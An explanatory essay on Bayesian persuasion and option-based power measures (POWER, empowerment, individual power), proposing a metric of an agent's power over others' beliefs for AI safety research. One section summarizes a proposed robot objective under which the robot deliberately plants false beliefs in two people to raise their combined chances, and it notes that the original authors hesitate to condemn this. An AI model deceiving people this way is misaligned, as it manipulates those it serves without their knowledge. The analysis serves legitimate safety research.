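# Bayesian persuasion and information design as measures of power over beliefs

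## What AI power measures count and how they treat other people's beliefs

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender chooses what information a receiver will get before she acts. Its central number, the persuasion value, is the highest expected payoff the sender can achieve through that choice. Information design is the general theory of choosing what one or more players learn while the rest of the game stays fixed. In both theories, the sender can influence the receiver's beliefs about the facts but not her options or preferences, and she then does whatever seems best to her.

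AI safety researchers worry that a capable AI system may gather power because power helps with almost any objective, and that people may gradually lose power as they hand decisions over to such systems. To help detect either process, researchers have built formal measures of how much power an agent has. The usual kind is an option-based power measure, which rates an agent's position by the outcomes or goals the agent could reach from there. Convincing other people is one way to reach outcomes, so one would expect it to affect the score, but where it enters the calculation depends on the details of the measure.

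### States, actions, policies and reward

Most of these measures are based on a model called the Markov decision process. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. For a cleaning robot, it might be the robot's position, its battery charge and which tiles are dirty. In each state the agent picks an action, and the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, possibly at random. A reward function R gives every state a number, which is higher the better the state suits some objective.

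Later reward usually counts for less, with reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The optimal value V(s, R) is the largest average discounted total reward that any policy can achieve from state s under reward function R. With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game, in which the next state depends on all the agents' actions.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, took over a view common among philosophers, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A reward function stands in for a goal, and V(s, R) for how well an agent in state s can achieve it. Averaging V(s, R) over a whole distribution of reward functions gives a first measure of ability across goals. Turner and colleagues corrected this average in two places and wrote the result in capitals:

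POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. Because a discounted total grows without limit as γ approaches 1, the factor in front converts it into something like reward per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER then does too.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end receives that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. If the agent can also move to a second state and stay there, it will settle in the better of the two. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so POWER rises to 2/3. Turner and colleagues also work out an intermediate case in which the second state sends the agent straight back after each visit. POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.58 for a very patient agent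 (γ close to 1).

Their main theorem is that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where somebody can switch the agent off, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. But the POWER score depends on the chosen distribution over reward functions, and a distribution that rewards only the dead end gives the dead end the highest score. This is one reason to criticize averaging over reward functions.

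### Empowerment

Empowerment does without goals altogether. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to later states, and Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, set out its current forms. A channel, in information theory, is anything that turns an input into an output, perhaps with noise. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the number of bits by which a look at the later state S′ reduces one's uncertainty about the action A. Capacity is the most that this can be:

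Empowerment(s) = maximum over ways of choosing A of I(A; S′ | s)

Without noise, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart and bring about. A lift with four working buttons for four floors gives its passenger log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the lift goes to a random floor whichever button she presses, she has 0 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a broader version, which covers the whole sequence of states over several steps and lets the agent react to events along the way.

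### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that bits of influence have no clear meaning in terms of attaining goals. They want a robot to look after the power of the people around it, so they need a measure of how much a person can get done. They call this measure individual power and build it in two steps.

A goal g is a set of states in which the person would count the goal as attained. The capability C(s, g) is the discounted probability that she reaches g from s if she pursues it. It equals 1 if s already lies in g. Otherwise it is γ times the average capability in the next state, or 0 if the game has ended. The second step adds up over all the goals she might have:

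Individual power(s) = log₂ of the sum over g of C(s, g)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. Among other things, the axioms require that renaming the goals or adding a goal nobody can reach leaves power unchanged, and that the power in two unconnected games is the sum of the power in each. Another axiom favours reaching goals reliably over reaching them by chance, which requires the exponent ζ to be greater than 1; they regard 2 as the natural choice. Someone who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power.

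The main difference from empowerment is the policy behind C. Empowerment is a maximum over every possible way of acting, whereas capability is based on a forecast of what this particular person would do, given her mistakes, habits and gaps in knowledge. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives an example with two buttons. A person wants either A or B, and a robot can arrange for one button to bring A and the other B. If the robot openly commits to that arrangement, a fully rational person always gets what she wants, and her individual power is 1 bit. If it keeps the plan secret, she presses at random, each capability falls to 1/2, and with ζ = 2 her individual power is log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = −1 bit. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases because the two buttons still lead to different results.

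The same forecast limits how many options are worth having. For a person who is more likely to pick better options but doesn't always do so, with the tendency set by a rationality parameter β, Heitzig and Potham find that individual power peaks at roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. At β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. Empowerment would keep rising with each added option.

So a person's own beliefs do affect her individual power, at least insofar as they change what she does. Her influence over other people's beliefs is a separate matter.

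### A chain of bounds between the measures

In November 2026 Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected empowerment and individual power through a third quantity. Suppose an observer does not know which of N goals a person is pursuing and watches what happens. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and the sequence of states, the number of bits the observer can expect to learn about the goal. Their theorem puts four quantities in order:

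floor B(s) ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

Directed information is the information that flows from actions to states under the person's actual behaviour. Empowerment is the maximum of this flow over all possible behaviour, so it is at least as large. The goal affects the world only through the actions, so the states cannot carry more information about the goal than the directed information. For the left-hand end, suppose the observer guesses the goal by checking which one came true. If people usually attain what they pursue, the guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality converts the low error rate into a minimum amount of information, B, which rises with individual power.

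The chain does not order individual power itself, which can exceed empowerment. In the paper's simulations of 50,000 randomly generated states, it did so on average, by 1.228 bits to 0.585. The chain's ordering held in every state, with a mean revelation of 0.497 bits and a mean floor of 0.274. But empowerment and revelation were highest in the same state in only 57.8% of the environments, even though conditions favoured agreement because every outcome counted as somebody's possible goal.

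Two counterexamples show why the bounds hold in only one direction. In the first, a person has three steps and four possible goals, each of which is to enter a different room. She stands in front of a board of seven switches that are irrelevant to all four goals. If the robot activates the switches and blocks the rooms, she can flip any one of the switches or wait, so she has eight distinguishable moves per step and an empowerment of 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. Her capability for every goal is zero, and nothing she does reveals which goal she has. If the robot instead freezes the switches and opens the rooms, she is certain to attain any goal she has. But only thirteen histories are then possible (entering one of four rooms at one of three times, or never entering), which reduces her empowerment to log₂ 13, about 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximised her empowerment would block the rooms.

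The second counterexample has two goals and an interface that achieves the intended goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. Revelation is 0.9 bits. If the interface is rewired so that each goal produces the other's outcome, an observer who knows the wiring still learns 0.9 bits, but both capabilities fall from 0.9 to 0 and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to 0.

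The paper is a preprint, and according to its disclosure, the language model Claude drafted the text and carried out the derivations under one author's direction. But the proofs use textbook inequalities, and the counterexamples are small enough to check by hand.

Goal revelation is the only quantity in the chain that concerns anyone's beliefs, in this case the observer's. It doesn't measure influence, because the observer never acts on those beliefs and the person isn't trying to change them. The rewired interface does show a problem with measuring influence over beliefs in bits, because a listener who reliably does the opposite of what a speaker wants produces as many bits as one who complies.

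### A trusted adviser, an ignored one and a forger

In a worked example, a prosecutor can report "guilty" or "innocent", and a judge then convicts or acquits. One judge trusts the prosecutor and follows the report, while another ignores it and always acquits. In everyday language, the prosecutor would have more power with the first judge than with the second.

A modeller has to decide where the model ends. Suppose it ends when the prosecutor files his report, leaving out the judge's response. The prosecutor can then reach two end states, one for each report. With uniform rewards, his POWER is 2/3. His empowerment is 1 bit, and so is his individual power if the two reports are the candidate goals and nothing is discounted. None of these numbers depends on the judge, so a prosecutor the judge trusts scores the same as one the judge ignores.

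Suppose instead that the model extends to the verdict. The modeller then includes the judge's response in the transition probabilities. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do this with the robot in their game. They multiply the probability of each robot action by the probability of the next state given that action, then sum over the robot's actions. The resulting table links the person's actions to later states and leaves out the robot. Heitzig and Potham's capability measure includes other people's behaviour in a similar way, averaged over the goals those people might have. For the trusted prosecutor, "guilty" leads to conviction and "innocent" to acquittal. For the ignored prosecutor, both reports lead to acquittal, so his POWER falls to 1/2 and his empowerment and individual power fall to zero.

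The scores also reflect partial trust. If the judge convicts on half of the "guilty" reports and never otherwise, POWER is about 0.58, while empowerment and individual power (with ζ = 2) are both about 0.32 bits. So an option-based power measure can reflect influence over beliefs if the modeller has described the listener's behaviour correctly.

A third prosecutor, whom no judge believes, has got hold of the court's seal and enters whatever verdict he likes. His table of transition probabilities and his scores are identical to the trusted prosecutor's.

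| Situation | POWER | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ends at the report, judge trusts it | 2/3 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Model ends at the report, judge ignores it | 2/3 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Model ends at the verdict, judge trusts the report | 2/3 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Model ends at the verdict, judge ignores the report | 1/2 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Model ends at the verdict, prosecutor forges it | 2/3 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

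POWER is computed from the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and a distribution of rewards. Empowerment needs only the states, actions and transition probabilities, while individual power also needs a family of goals and a model of how the person pursues them. For each measure, two situations with the same inputs get the same score, however the transition probabilities came about. The score reflects influence over beliefs only if the inputs include the listener's response, and even then no one can tell from the score whether the agent convinced people or forced them.

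Including the judge's beliefs in the state would distinguish a forged conviction that leaves her thinking the defendant innocent from a case in which she has changed her mind. This is probably the right place to start, but it does not yet produce a separate term for power over beliefs. Under independent, identically distributed rewards, POWER treats a state of the judge's mind like any other state. Individual power treats all goals alike by axiom, whether they concern a belief or the position of a chair. The modeller would still have to single out the outcomes that consist in a belief and supply the probability that a given report moves the judge to a given belief, which requires a theory of how people revise their beliefs.

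### Belief manipulation as a side effect

Heitzig and Potham propose a robot that tries, within limits, to raise a long-term total of human power. They expect that it might give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour where true beliefs would leave those people less able to attain their goals, and they list strategic manipulation of human beliefs among the possible effects of the objective. They offer this as a hypothesis, without formal analysis. They do not call such manipulation an outright defect, because the robot would do it only where it raised aggregate human power.

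The 2025 version includes a small worked example in which two people each have a single goal and choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each attains her goal with probability 3/4. If only one defects, the defector is certain to succeed and the cooperator succeeds with probability 1/3. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6. Each person therefore does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. The robot can choose among four starting states that have the same transition probabilities and differ only in what the two people believe about each other.

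With correct beliefs, one person defects and has a chance of 1, while the other gives way and has a chance of 1/3. If the robot makes each falsely believe that the other will defect, both cooperate and each has a chance of 3/4. The robot's objective penalises low capability, especially in the person who has least. With Heitzig and Potham's preferred settings of ζ = 2 and ξ = 1 (ξ sets the aversion to inequality), the sum behind the penalty is 10 under true beliefs and about 3.6 under false ones, so the robot deceives them. Heitzig and Potham understandably hesitate to condemn this, since the worse-off person more than doubles her chances. But it is an odd kind of empowerment, because it depends on neither person knowing what the other is about to do.

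This case also shows that two states can differ only in people's beliefs and still lead to different outcomes. Yet the objective does not measure the robot's power over those beliefs, only the consequences for the goals. As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty on the gap between how people believe others will behave and how others will actually behave. This would discourage lies about how others will behave, but it would not penalise a robot that steered people by choosing which true facts about anything else to show them. Heitzig and Potham also leave for later work the question of how far one person can influence another's capability and power.

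Is there a separate term that measures only influence over beliefs? It would have to be positive for the prosecutor whom the judge trusts, and zero for both the one she ignores and the one with the stolen seal.

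## Bayesian persuasion and the concavification value

One candidate for such a term is the extra payoff a sender gets by choosing what the receiver learns, compared with leaving her uninformed. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how to calculate it for a receiver who updates her beliefs correctly, knows exactly how the sender generates her information, and knows that he chose that method for his own benefit. Even so, the sender can often change what she does, sometimes by a lot.

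### The model

The state of the world, ω, has finitely many possible values. The sender and receiver share a prior μ₀, which gives every state a positive probability. The receiver chooses an action a and gets a payoff u(a, ω). The sender gets v(a, ω), which depends on her action and may also depend on the state. His only choice is a signal π, which consists of a set of messages and, for each state ω, a probability π(s | ω) of each message s.

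Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, sets out the order of events:

1. The sender chooses a signal.
2. The receiver sees which signal he chose.
3. Chance picks the state according to the prior.
4. Chance picks a message according to the signal's probabilities for that state.
5. The receiver sees the message.
6. The receiver acts.

Under the commitment assumption, the sender fixes the signal before the state is settled and cannot alter or hide the message afterwards.

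The receiver's part is mechanical. After message s she uses Bayes' rule to form her posterior, in which the probability of state ω is

μ_s(ω) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) / Pr(s)

where Pr(s) is the overall probability of the message, the sum of π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) over all states. She then takes whichever action has the highest expected payoff under μ_s.

If the receiver is indifferent between two actions, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she takes the one the sender prefers. This assumption changes his payoff very little. If she broke ties the other way, he could make his message slightly more convincing and get almost as much, but there would be no best signal because he could always come a little closer to the tie.

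### The prosecutor's best investigation

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example has a prosecutor as sender and a judge as receiver. Both start out believing that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. If she believes the probability of guilt is μ, convicting gives her μ on average and acquitting gives her 1 − μ, so she convicts when μ is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. His signal is an investigation. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

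Suppose first that he investigates nothing. The judge's belief stays at 0.3, which is below 0.5, so she always acquits. Acquittal is her default action, and the conviction rate is 0 percent.

Now suppose the investigation always uncovers the truth. Her belief goes to 1 if the defendant is guilty, which happens with probability 0.3, and to 0 otherwise, so she convicts 30 percent of the time.

The prosecutor's best investigation lies between these two. It has two possible results, g (for "guilty") and i (for "innocent"). A guilty defendant always produces g. An innocent one produces g with probability 3/7 and i with probability 4/7. The judge's calculations are then:

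- Pr(g) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6
- Pr(guilty | g) = (0.3 × 1)/0.6 = 0.5
- Pr(i) = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4
- Pr(guilty | i) = (0.3 × 0)/0.4 = 0

The judge convicts whenever she sees the signal g, which is 60 percent of the time. She knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that half of those she convicts are innocent. But when she sees g, guilt and innocence are equally likely, so acquitting would be no better by her own standards.

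Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, derives the same signal by sorting ten defendants into two bins. Full disclosure puts the three guilty defendants in a "convict" bin and the seven innocent ones in an "acquit" bin. If the prosecutor moves one innocent defendant into the "convict" bin, the guilty share there falls to 3/4, and the judge still convicts all four. She also convicts everyone in the bin after he moves a second, which lowers the share to 3/5, and a third, which lowers it to 1/2. A fourth would lower it to 3/7, and she would acquit everyone, so he stops at three, with six defendants in the "convict" bin.

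The judge acquits only when she is certain of innocence. If some guilty defendants produced i, the prosecutor could make them produce g instead, which would make g both more frequent and more convincing. And when she convicts, she is exactly indifferent between the two verdicts. If she strictly preferred to convict after g, he could let a few more innocent defendants produce it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove general versions of both properties. Whenever an optimal signal leads the receiver to the action that is worst for the sender in every state, she is certain that this action is right for her. Whenever it leaves her with some doubt about every state, she is indifferent between two actions, if the sender gains from persuasion and a few special payoff functions are set aside. (The second result is for a finite number of actions.)

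### Bayes plausibility

The prosecutor's problem was small enough to solve by moving defendants between bins. In general there are too many possible signals to check one at a time, so Kamenica and Gentzkow search through distributions of posteriors instead. To the sender, a signal is a lottery over what the receiver will believe. The prosecutor's optimal investigation creates a 0.6 chance that the judge assigns probability 0.5 to guilt and a 0.4 chance that she assigns it probability 0.

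Bayes plausibility requires that these posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, average to the prior. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Every signal meets this requirement. Multiplying Bayes' rule by Pr(s) and summing over the messages gives the average posterior probability of state ω as the sum of π(s | ω) μ₀(ω). This equals μ₀(ω) because the probabilities π(s | ω) sum to 1 across messages in each state. Liang explains the intuition by asking why, if you expect that more information will change your mind, you haven't changed it already.

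So the prosecutor cannot make the judge think worse of defendants on average. If one message raises her suspicion, another must lower it. He still gains, because she would acquit at 0.3 anyway, so lowering her suspicion to 0 loses him no convictions.

The converse is less obvious. Any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior can come from some signal, and the proof consists in building that signal. Suppose that the sender wants posterior μ_s to occur with probability τ_s, for a list of messages s, and that these posteriors average to μ₀. Let him send message s in state ω with probability

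π(s | ω) = μ_s(ω) τ_s / μ₀(ω)

Three checks are enough.

1. In each state the probabilities must add up to 1. The sum of μ_s(ω) τ_s over the messages is the average posterior probability of ω, which equals μ₀(ω) by assumption, and μ₀(ω)/μ₀(ω) = 1.
2. Message s must occur with probability τ_s. Its overall probability is the sum over states of π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) = μ_s(ω) τ_s. Since μ_s is a probability distribution, this comes to τ_s.
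3. The receiver must end up believing μ_s. By Bayes' rule her posterior is π(s | ω) μ₀(ω)/τ_s, which is μ_s(ω).

For posteriors of 0.5 and 0 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the formula gives π(g | guilty) = 0.5 × 0.6/0.3 = 1 and π(g | innocent) = 0.5 × 0.6/0.7 = 3/7, which is the prosecutor's signal. The formula also works for targets that serve him less well. For example, he could have the judge believe 0.9 with probability 0.25 and 0.1 with probability 0.75, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. The test would then have to incriminate a guilty defendant with probability 0.9 × 0.25/0.3 = 0.75 and an innocent one with probability 0.1 × 0.25/0.7, about 0.036. Of the defendants this test incriminates, 90 percent are guilty, compared with 50 percent under the optimal test, but it gets him convictions only 25 percent of the time.

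Together, the two directions completely describe what a sender can do to a Bayesian receiver's beliefs. Game theorists had already proved the converse as the splitting lemma. *Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information (2013)* presents it as a formal account of how far an informed player can "manipulate" an uninformed player's belief by a public announcement.

The result assumes that the sender can find out the whole truth, which few prosecutors can do. Kamenica and Gentzkow answer that one can define the state as the outcome of the most informative investigation available. The mathematics stays the same, but the sender can have much less power over the receiver's beliefs. Suppose the best forensic test in existence moves the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty to 0.45 half of the time and to 0.15 the other half. Any vaguer version of the test leaves her belief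 between those two numbers, so it never reaches the 0.5 needed for a conviction.

### The persuasion value

Let v̂(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and acts on it. Kamenica points out that μ affects this payoff in two ways. It determines the receiver's action, and, because Bayesian beliefs are right on average, it also gives the true odds of each state, which matter if the sender cares about the state. The prosecutor doesn't care about the state, so his v̂ is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. The sender chooses posteriors that average to the prior and make the average of v̂ as high as possible.

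With two states, the sender's problem can be solved on a graph with the probability of guilt on the horizontal axis and v̂ on the vertical axis. A signal that leads to two posteriors, one below the prior μ₀ and one above it, corresponds to two points on the graph of v̂. The sender's expected payoff is the height at μ₀ of the straight line joining them, because the weights that average the two posteriors to μ₀ also average the two payoffs. He does best with the pair of points whose line is highest at μ₀.

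The concavification of v̂, written V, gives this greatest height at every prior. It is the smallest concave function that lies on or above v̂. A function is concave if no line segment between two points on its graph passes above the graph. V looks like a string stretched tightly over the top of v̂. Kamenica and Gentzkow call V the concave closure, and *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information (2025)* calls it the concave envelope.

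The sender can't get more than V(μ₀). His payoff from any signal is the average of v̂ over the posteriors, which is at most the average of V over the posteriors because V is never below v̂. Since V is concave, that average is at most V at the average posterior, which is V(μ₀). He can also achieve V(μ₀), because the point (μ₀, V(μ₀)) is a weighted average of points on the graph of v̂, and the construction above turns any such average into a signal. (The rule for ties ensures that the maximum exists.) The persuasion value is therefore V(μ₀).

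The sender also never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. If two messages lead her to take the same action, he can merge them into one without changing her behaviour. Each message then amounts to a recommendation that she is willing to follow.

For the prosecutor, V has a simple formula. Let the judge convict when her belief is at least some threshold t, and suppose that the prior is below t. If she convicts with probability q, her belief averages at least t in those cases and at least 0 in the others, so her average belief is at least qt. Bayes plausibility makes that average equal to μ₀, so q can be at most μ₀/t. The prosecutor reaches this limit by splitting her belief between 0 and t. If the prior is already at t or above, he says nothing and she convicts every time. So

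V(μ₀) = min(1, μ₀/t)

With t = 0.5, v̂ steps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5. V rises linearly from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays at 1. At the prior of 0.3, V is 0.6 and v̂ is 0, so the persuasion gain, V(μ₀) minus v̂(μ₀), is 0.6.

The prosecutor's maximum conviction rate depends heavily on the judge's threshold. A judge who regards convicting an innocent person as nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one has a threshold of 0.9, so the prosecutor can get convictions in at most 0.3/0.9, or one third, of cases. This is barely more than the 30 percent he would get by disclosing everything. Much of his success in the original example therefore comes from the judge convicting on even odds.

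With a prior of 1/3 and a threshold of 1/2, the formula gives a maximum conviction probability of 2/3, the same maximum that *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities (2026)* cites for its version of the case. The paper then lets the prosecutor tell the judge only some of his signal's probabilities, so she has to form her own view of the rest. He can then get a conviction every time. The limit of μ₀/t therefore depends on the receiver knowing the whole signal, as in step 2 of the timing.

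The same formula applies outside the courtroom. Kamenica describes a model by Edward Lazear in which police want drivers to keep to the speed limit but have too few officers to patrol every mile. Suppose there are 10 officers for 100 miles of road, speeding on a mile is worth 20 to a driver, and the fine is 100. A driver slows down where she thinks the chance of an officer is at least 20/100 = 0.2. If the police patrol at random over the whole road, the chance is 0.1 on each mile and everyone speeds everywhere. If they always patrol the same 10 miles, drivers learn which ones and slow down only there. But if they announce that they patrol at random within a particular 50 miles, the chance is 0.2 on each of those miles and drivers obey on half of the road, which is the share given by the formula, min(1, 0.1/0.2) = 0.5.

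Drawing V works for two or three states. Kamenica notes that with more states, concavification still reveals some features of the best signal but no longer gives the solution. He also reports a result of Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu that computing the sender's highest payoff is, in general, extremely hard (#P-hard), although there are fast algorithms for special cases and for approximate answers. This matters for using the persuasion value as a routine measurement.

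When the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's average estimate of the state, it can be graphed against that estimate alone. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the concavification of this graph correctly reveals whether the sender can gain, but may exaggerate how much he can get. Suppose the state is −1, 0 or 1, and the sender's payoff is the square of the receiver's estimate. The concavification is then 1 everywhere. But to get 1, the sender would need the receiver to be certain of −1 or of 1 every time, which is impossible if the state is sometimes 0. If the prior probability of 0 is one half, his maximum expected payoff is 0.5.

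### When the sender gains

If v̂ is concave, it is its own concavification, so V(μ₀) = v̂(μ₀) and the gain is zero at every prior. The sender can do no better than saying nothing, because spreading out the receiver's beliefs cannot raise the average of v̂. If v̂ is convex, meaning that every straight line between two points on its graph lies on or above the graph, spreading out beliefs never lowers the average. Full disclosure is then optimal because it spreads beliefs as far as possible.

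Both cases turn up in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. The state ω is the socially best policy, a number between 0 and 1. The politician wants to get as close to it as possible, so she sets the policy at her expected value of ω. The lobbyist wants the policy αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is an extreme position above 1 and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight his ideal policy gives to the facts. Both lose the square of the distance from their ideal. Once the terms that average out to the same amount under every signal are removed, the lobbyist's payoff is

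(2α − 1) × (the politician's expected value of ω)²

If α is above 1/2, this is convex and he should commission a study that reveals everything. If α is below 1/2, it is concave and he should commission no study. At exactly 1/2, all studies are equally good for him.

Surprisingly, the lobbyist's choice of study does not depend on ω*. A lobbyist with an extreme position behaves like one with a mild position, as long as α is the same. This follows from Bayes plausibility. The politician's policy equals her expected value of ω, which averages to the prior expectation whatever she learns, so no study can push policy towards ω* on average. A study can only change how closely policy follows the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that this fits badly with industry-funded studies, which often seem to favour the industry. They suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that the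 funders may be able to distort the results afterwards, or that the real payoffs may differ from those in the example.

The prosecutor's step function is neither concave nor convex. For cases like his, Kamenica and Gentzkow give a test that doesn't require a graph. The sender can gain only if there is a belief that, if he held it himself, he would rather the receiver shared than have her take her default action, the one she would choose at the prior. This condition alone is not enough, but he is sure to gain if she also prefers her default action to every other action by a positive margin at the prior. He can then sometimes move her belief a long way in the direction he wants, and otherwise move it slightly the other way without changing her action. At a prior of 0.3, the judge expects 0.7 from acquitting and 0.3 from convicting, so the margin is 0.4.

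When the receiver has finitely many actions, she has such a margin at almost every prior. But the sender's gain can become arbitrarily small as the number of available actions grows, so this does not mean that senders nearly always have a lot of power.

Uncertainty about the receiver can also shrink the sender's gain from persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle a receiver with private information by averaging v̂ over what she might know or want. Suppose the prosecutor doesn't know the judge's threshold and thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A judge with belief μ then convicts with probability μ, so v̂(μ) = μ. This function is linear, and therefore both concave and convex, so every investigation gives a conviction rate of 30 percent, as does no investigation at all. The prosecutor can still produce the same distributions of belief as before, but his gain falls from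 0.6 to zero because changing the judge's beliefs no longer raises the average conviction rate.

### Aumann and Maschler's repeated games

Concavification is much older than Bayesian persuasion. In the 1960s the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired a group of game theorists, among them Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns. Kamenica recounts that one worry was that the way the Americans negotiated over a series of conferences might give the Russians clues about the American arsenal. The group's reports laid the foundations of a field but were very hard to get hold of until 1995, when Aumann and Maschler published them in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. Sorin, in his review of the book, recalls his own difficulty getting them.

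In their basic model, two players repeatedly play one game, chosen at random from several in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Only one player learns which game was chosen. Each sees the other's moves, and both care about their long-run average payoff. The informed player faces a dilemma because acting on what he knows reveals it to his opponent.

Let p be the probability that the first of two possible games is being played, and let u(p) be the payoff per round that the informed player can guarantee if he ignores his information, which keeps the other player's belief at p. Renault (2018), an encyclopedia article also titled *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives three small examples with p = 1/2. In the first, u(p) = −p(1 − p) is convex, and the informed player should use his knowledge openly. In the second, u(p) = p(1 − p) is concave, and he should play as if he knew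 nothing.

The third example is more like the prosecutor's. Revealing everything or nothing gives the informed player 0 in the long run. He can do better by choosing one of two moves at random at the start and playing it every round. He picks the first move with probability 3/4 in one game and 1/4 in the other. His opponent's belief then shifts from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4. Since u equals 1 at both beliefs, the informed player secures 1 per round.

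Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the infinitely repeated game is the concavification of u at the prior. The informed player can get at least this much by using the splitting lemma to move his opponent to the most favourable beliefs. He cannot get more because his opponent's beliefs eventually settle down, after which he reveals practically nothing new and can secure no more than u at the belief she has reached. Those final beliefs average to the prior, so his average payoff is at most the concavification. Sorin notes that the informed player may get slightly more if the game lasts only n rounds, but the excess per round is at most a constant divided by √n.

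Kamenica and Gentzkow credit this work and explain why the mathematics is the same. The informed player's early moves don't affect his long-run average payoff, so they can be treated as pure messages, and the equilibrium concept implicitly lets him commit to a plan. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) show that the most he can guarantee is still the concavification if the long-run average is replaced with any payoff that doesn't depend on any finite number of early rounds. But with these payoffs the game may have no value, because the other player may be unable to hold him to that amount.

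Kamenica and Gentzkow added a model in which someone simply chooses the information. The sender and receiver no longer have to be opponents, and they can have any preferences over actions and states. This let Kamenica and Gentzkow ask when persuasion benefits the sender and what the best signal looks like. Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo had published a similar model in 2007, but their sender could choose only how many times to repeat one fixed type of test, and concavification needs the full range of signals. Aumann and Maschler's method had stayed within the study of repeated games for decades. Kamenica thinks that making the choice of information explicit opened the method to other subjects, which now include school grading, bank stress tests and medical research.

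### Three prosecutors again

We now apply the same test to the persuasion gain that the option-based power measures failed. In this worked example, all three prosecutors want a conviction and the prior is 0.3.

| Prosecutor | v̂ at the prior | Persuasion value | Persuasion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge trusts his reports | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The judge acquits whatever she believes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
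| He enters the verdict himself with the stolen seal | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the forger, v̂ is 1 at every belief, so nothing the judge learns can make any difference to him. The persuasion value alone would rate him above the prosecutor she trusts. Subtracting the payoff he would get without any information removes what he achieves by force, and leaves only what he achieves through her beliefs. (If a judge ignores a prosecutor because she suspects him of misreporting, rather than because she always acquits, he lacks commitment and the formula does not apply to him.)

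So the gain gives the right answer in all three cases, but it behaves oddly when the prior changes. At a prior of 0.49, the trusted prosecutor's gain is 0.98. At 0.5 it is zero, because the judge now convicts without his help, yet it would be strange to say that he has lost all influence over her. At a prior of 0.6, he gains nothing if he wants a conviction. If he wanted an acquittal instead, and the judge acquitted when indifferent, the right investigation would get him one 80 percent of the time.

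## From the value for one goal to a measure of control

The persuasion value depends on the sender's goal. At a prior of 0.6, the gain was zero for a prosecutor who wanted convictions but large for one who wanted acquittals. Both face the same judge with the same freedom to investigate, so a measure of control over her should arguably give them the same score. To build such a measure, we have to consider more than one goal or leave goals out.

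### Four numbers for one judge

Suppose a judge convicts when her belief in guilt is at least 0.5, and let p be the prior probability of guilt. For a prosecutor who wants convictions, the persuasion value is min(1, 2p). At a prior of 0.3, the value and the gain are both 0.6.

The range drops the goal and covers every conviction rate that some investigation can produce. Its top end is the value. For the bottom end, note that a sender who wants acquittals has the same problem with the verdicts swapped, so he can get acquittals at a rate of min(1, 2(1 − p)). (The judge settles ties in favour of whichever sender she faces.) The conviction rate can therefore fall as low as max(0, 2p − 1). Rates in between are possible too, because the sender can toss a coin to choose between two investigations and tell the judge which one he is running. The width of the range is

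2 × min(p, 1 − p)

At a prior of 0.3, conviction rates run from 0 to 0.6.

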